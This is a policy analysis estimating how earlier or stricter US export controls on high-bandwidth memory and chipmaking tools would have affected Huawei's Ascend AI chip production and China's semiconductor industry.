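If the United States had banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in August 2024, Huawei would have lost the memory for roughly 640,000 Ascend 910Cs, about as many as it shipped in 2025. Removing only the 29-day compliance period would probably have denied it memory for fewer than 200,000. With no ban, Huawei might have produced nearly twice as much computing power in 2026 as Epoch AI expects. Blacklisting CXMT and applying the rules to Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would have changed little by 2026, but could matter a great deal by 2030. These are rough estimates, and most depend on SemiAnalysis's count of the memory stockpile.

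### No ban on memory

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated how many Ascend chips Huawei could build with unlimited HBM. For 2026 they estimated more than 5 million 910Cs, compared with about 300,000 if no more foreign memory reached China. The gap for 2025 was much smaller, 1.175 million Ascends compared with 805,000, because Huawei still had its stockpile.

Five million 910Cs would need 10 million logic dies. At a 30% yield, SMIC gets about 24 working dies from a wafer, so it would have to start roughly 35,000 wafers a month, more than half its estimated advanced capacity for 2026. At an 18% yield, it would need almost all of that capacity. The chips would also need 40 million stacks of HBM, about 70% of what Samsung could make in a year for all its customers, judging by its capacity in late 2024. Even without a ban, Chinese buyers would have had to compete with other buyers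 for memory.

A more modest estimate starts from what China was already buying. If Chinese buyers had kept taking 30% of Samsung's output, the share of revenue that Reuters (2024) reported for the first half of 2024, they would have received about 17 million stacks in 2026. With Epoch AI's allowances of 80% for Huawei's share and 80% for packaging yield, a million stacks supplies:

1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 8 = 80,000 chips

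Seventeen million memory stacks would therefore be enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Huawei could also have made the Ascend 950s that don't depend on foreign memory, adding the equivalent of another 500,000 H100s. The total would be 1.6 million, compared with Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000, so on these assumptions the ban cut Huawei's computing power in 2026 by about 45%.

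The true figure could be higher, because China mostly bought older, cheaper memory, so its share of stacks was larger than its share of revenue. It could also be lower, because Samsung might have given the capacity to customers who wanted newer memory. Either way, Huawei would still have had far less computing power than Nvidia, about 7% as much instead of 4%.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 against the outcome

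SemiAnalysis based its lower figure on its forecast of 2 million HBM stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910C chips. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese HBM would support 240,000 chips, but its estimate is not for the 910C, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

| | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
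| Model | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
| Stacks per chip | 8 | 4 |
| Memory per chip | 128 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Total memory in the chips | 32–38 million gigabytes | 23 million gigabytes |
| H100-equivalents | 200,000–240,000 | 120,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate implies about half as many stacks and half as much computing power. It also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafer capacity, so it isn't independent confirmation. Chinese HBM has probably done worse than SemiAnalysis forecast, even though the chip counts are similar.

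SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's total output to fall in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates it at 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000. The largest part of the difference is the 750,000 chips that use slower memory, an option SemiAnalysis had considered and dismissed. Some also comes from stockpiled memory, which lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected, and from smuggling, which its forecast explicitly excluded.

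SemiAnalysis's forecast looks better if we count only chips with HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei will make about 750,000 Ascends with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025, and that their combined computing power will fall from 530,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis was right that a shortage of HBM would stop production of these chips from growing, but it underestimated how much Huawei could do without HBM. Its comparison of 5 million chips with 300,000 therefore greatly overstates what the ban achieved.

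### No notice, or a ban by August 2024

The effect of the delay depends on whether Samsung's final rush of 7 million stacks came in December or over the whole quarter. The table below shows both cases. Both assume that Samsung's other 4.4 million stacks arrived at a steady rate from January 2024, and that every million stacks is enough for 80,000 910Cs.

| Alternative | If the rush came in December | If it was spread over October–December |
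|---|---|---|
| Ban in force on 2 December, with the same leaks | 7.0 million stacks, 560,000 chips | 2.3 million stacks, 190,000 chips |
| Ban in force on 2 December, with no leaks | 7.0 million stacks, 560,000 chips | 6.0 million stacks, 480,000 chips |
| Ban in force on 1 August | 8.6 million stacks, 690,000 chips | 8.0 million stacks, 640,000 chips |

The table leaves out the 1.6 million stacks that came through other channels, because nobody has published their dates. Those stacks would add at most 130,000 chips.

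If the rush of memory shipments came in December, the compliance period did the most to weaken the rules. If the rush was spread over the quarter, which fits Samsung's production capacity much better, most of the memory had left Korea before BIS published the rules, so leaks about the rules weakened them more than the compliance period did.

An August ban would have deprived Huawei of about 6.4 million stacks, nearly a year's supply at its 2025 rate of use, so its stockpile would have run out around mid-2025 instead of mid-2026. The lost chip production would have been about 510,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as Huawei's entire output in 2025.

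An August ban was a real possibility. TrendForce reported on 7 August, in *Chinese Tech Giants Reportedly Stockpile Samsung’s HBM ahead of Potential U.S. Restrictions* (2024), that the restrictions might come as early as the end of that month. Waiting until 31 August would have reduced the number of chips forgone only from about 640,000 to 600,000. Buyers would still have had a few weeks' warning, too little time for Samsung to make more HBM for them.

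A ban whose details did not leak in advance is less realistic. Chinese firms had begun stockpiling before there was anything specific to leak, and a package that needed agreement from several departments and foreign governments was unlikely to stay secret.

These estimates are also closer to upper limits on what Huawei would have permanently lost. It could have kept its spare TSMC dies until it found more memory, or it could have smuggled more HBM or switched to slower memory sooner. Chinese AI developers would have lost less than Huawei, because they could still legally buy Nvidia's H20 at the time, which already included HBM.

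Earlier or stricter rules would have cost Samsung some revenue. Eight million memory stacks were worth between $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion, depending on the price per stack.

### Listing CXMT and binding allied toolmakers

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) provides the best evidence on how a listing affects a Chinese company. It compares companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, using financial records from 2012 to 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency.

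CXMT would probably have shrunk less than that. It had already stockpiled tools, it has state backing, and memory prices have since risen sharply. The averages also cover many industries, and the data don't show whether listed companies moved business into new affiliates. But a listing could have hurt CXMT in ways that revenue doesn't measure, above all by ending its technical help from American toolmakers.

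Even a very effective listing would have barely changed AI chip output so far, because so few chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese memory makers start 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, enough for Huawei to produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents. If tighter controls on all Chinese memory makers halved their HBM output, Huawei would lose about half a million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 6–9 million in the 2030 scenario.

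Binding Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would also have taken time to have an effect. In 2025 Huawei had more logic dies than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them, so slower growth at SMIC would not have reduced its output of 910Cs. Slower growth might have affected the Ascend 950PR in 2026, which doesn't use HBM. But published estimates suggest all Ascends together need only about an eighth of SMIC's advanced capacity, and Huawei gets priority there, so other Chinese chip designers would probably have been affected first.

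The clearest success of allied controls came from blocking machines before any arrived. In July 2019, according to CSIS, Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for ASML to sell SMIC an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. SMIC still has none. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits that policy with holding down Huawei's production, but argues that the 2022 controls left a critical gap by letting Chinese chipmakers acquire older immersion machines. By December 2024, China had been buying those machines in large numbers for two years. A stricter rule could have stopped new deliveries and perhaps servicing, but it couldn't have removed the machines China already had.

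In ChinaTalk's spring 2025 interview, Dylan Patel complained that the government had its priorities "backwards" because it restricted Nvidia's H20 before it properly banned chipmaking equipment. His criticism makes sense if the goal is to limit China's output in 2030, but controls on memory and finished chips were more useful for limiting it in 2025 and 2026.

### Whether foreign suppliers would replace American ones

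China could hardly have bought HBM from someone else, because the ban covered all three major suppliers. Opponents of stricter rules argue that China would simply switch suppliers, and that argument has more support for tools than for HBM.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied monthly trade from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other destinations, and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. After the US controls of 2020 to 2023, chipmaking equipment exports to China from countries other than the US were 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year, higher than the comparison predicts. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. American exports of chips fell by 21%.

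The study can't fully separate the effect of the controls from that of China's own push to build chip plants, which raised demand for the same machines. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for changes in Chinese demand across broader product groups, their 66% figure falls to about 37%. They also found no significant drop in American equipment exports, although a drop would be expected if foreign suppliers were mainly taking American business. Some of the growth came from Singapore, where American toolmakers have factories. The evidence therefore fits a Chinese rush to buy from all suppliers at least as well as it fits foreign suppliers replacing American ones.

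*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, modelled a complete and sudden end to American chip sales to China. American firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, while firms in mainland China would gain only $9 billion.

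That scenario is far more extreme than any version of the December rules, but it is still informative because most of the lost business goes to companies in countries friendly to the United States. The argument is therefore an objection to the United States acting alone, and a reason to bind Japanese suppliers too rather than list CXMT while exempting Japan. Bonnet and colleagues likewise conclude that coordinated controls may work better than unilateral ones.

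ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) makes a related concession by objecting mainly to controls on chips and contrasting them with controls on equipment that is a true choke point. HBM is a chip, but it was also a choke point because only three companies supplied it.

Less evidence supports the related fear that lost Chinese sales would leave American firms with too little money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no impact of recent controls on innovation.

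### Whether allies would refuse and China retaliate

The premise that allies would have refused is the hardest to test, because the United States threatened to apply its rules to Japanese and Dutch sales but never did. Both governments had accepted some controls before but resisted going further in 2024. South Korea's case suggests that pressure doesn't always cause a rupture. Allen noted in his December 2024 CSIS report that South Korea might prefer being subject to the American rule to adopting its own, because China would have less reason to punish it. Japan and the Netherlands might have reasoned the same way, but they had more business to lose and their own export control systems to defend.

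China retaliated the day after BIS announced the rules by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Within a week it also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. Foreign officials told CSIS that Chinese diplomats had privately admitted that earlier antitrust actions against chip companies were retaliation for export controls.

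In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, a much more powerful threat. Patel and colleagues describe this as part of the backlash against chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart the shipments. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs, so chip controls weren't the only cause.

All of this followed rules that critics consider weak, and there is no good evidence on how much more Beijing would have done in response to stricter ones. But waiting also made it harder to list CXMT, because once China had shown what it could do with rare earths, the Trump administration held back to avoid friction. Listing the company in December 2024 might have been less risky.

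### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

CSIS has published work on both sides of this argument. In November 2024, Allen showed that China's drive to replace foreign tools long predates the controls. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets for domestic chipmaking tools, including an immersion lithography machine before 2025 and an extreme ultraviolet one before 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the first Biden controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and became highly competitive in electric cars, although the United States put no export controls on either industry.

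Despite the government's plans, Chinese chipmakers mostly went on buying better foreign machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls changed this by making foreign supply look unreliable. It puts the domestic share of China's tool market at 10–15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In etching and thin-film deposition, the share has reached 40%. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* similarly says that broad, unilateral American controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American tools.

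The long history of Chinese industrial plans doesn't refute this argument, and most of the recent growth came after Allen wrote. Some of Allen's own evidence supports the argument. The flash-memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on the campaign full time. The company was responding to what Washington had done to other Chinese firms.

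But the YMTC case also suggests that milder rules would not have kept Chinese companies from changing suppliers. If fear of future controls is enough to make them switch, Washington had already created most of that incentive by 2024. Allen concludes that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits. That is persuasive for American tools but less so for Japanese and Dutch ones, which many Chinese chipmakers still preferred. Cutting those off would have given Chinese toolmakers many new customers but also made it harder for them to get foreign parts.

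Studies disagree about whether US restrictions have increased or reduced Chinese innovation. Several studies reviewed by Albertson and colleagues found that companies spent more on research and filed more patents after the United States listed them. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that US restrictions reduced both the number and the quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because those companies worked less with American inventors. The declines were smaller at companies that were already strong innovators. Patents are only an indirect measure of whether a company can make a working etcher or a stack of HBM, and none of these studies isolates the effect of the December 2024 rules.

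The argument that an earlier ban would have pushed China toward self-sufficiency is weak for HBM. In February 2024, CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make HBM, so it was already trying to replace Samsung while Samsung's memory was still available. An August ban would have given CXMT a stronger reason to hurry, but its low yields in late 2026 suggest that something other than motivation was holding it back.

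### Speed against consultation

The two rules in the December package run to more than 200 pages. Allen concluded from the package that "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" controls generally work better than elaborate ones that arrive too late. The United States had updated its controls about once a year, while Chinese buyers could place large orders within weeks of a rumour of new ones.

The case for consultation is that a rule written quickly can be badly designed or easy to evade. Raimondo's point about foreign suppliers applies to most chipmaking tools, and officials need technical advice to tell a machine for advanced chips from one for ordinary factories. Allen himself lists the poorly chosen performance limits in the 2022 rules among the government's mistakes. Frequent updates also lead buyers to expect new controls, which gives them a reason to stockpile.

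Consulting allies was much more valuable for the controls on chipmaking tools than for the ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The tool controls covered dozens of machines from several countries, and they worked poorly without cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands. The HBM ban needed one technical threshold and applied to three companies, all within reach of American law. South Korea's cooperation would have helped with enforcement, but neither Japan nor the Netherlands had to agree.

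BIS could therefore have issued the memory ban on its own in August and continued negotiating over tools until December. Its letter halting TSMC's shipments of AI chips that November showed it could move quickly. A memory ban would probably have needed a formal rule instead of a letter, because most HBM came from Korean factories that existing US rules didn't fully cover. Issuing that rule separately would have exposed Samsung to sudden losses and might have warned Chinese buyers about the tool controls to come. But those buyers were already stockpiling tools, and delaying the memory ban for the larger package gave Huawei time to collect nearly a year's supply of HBM.
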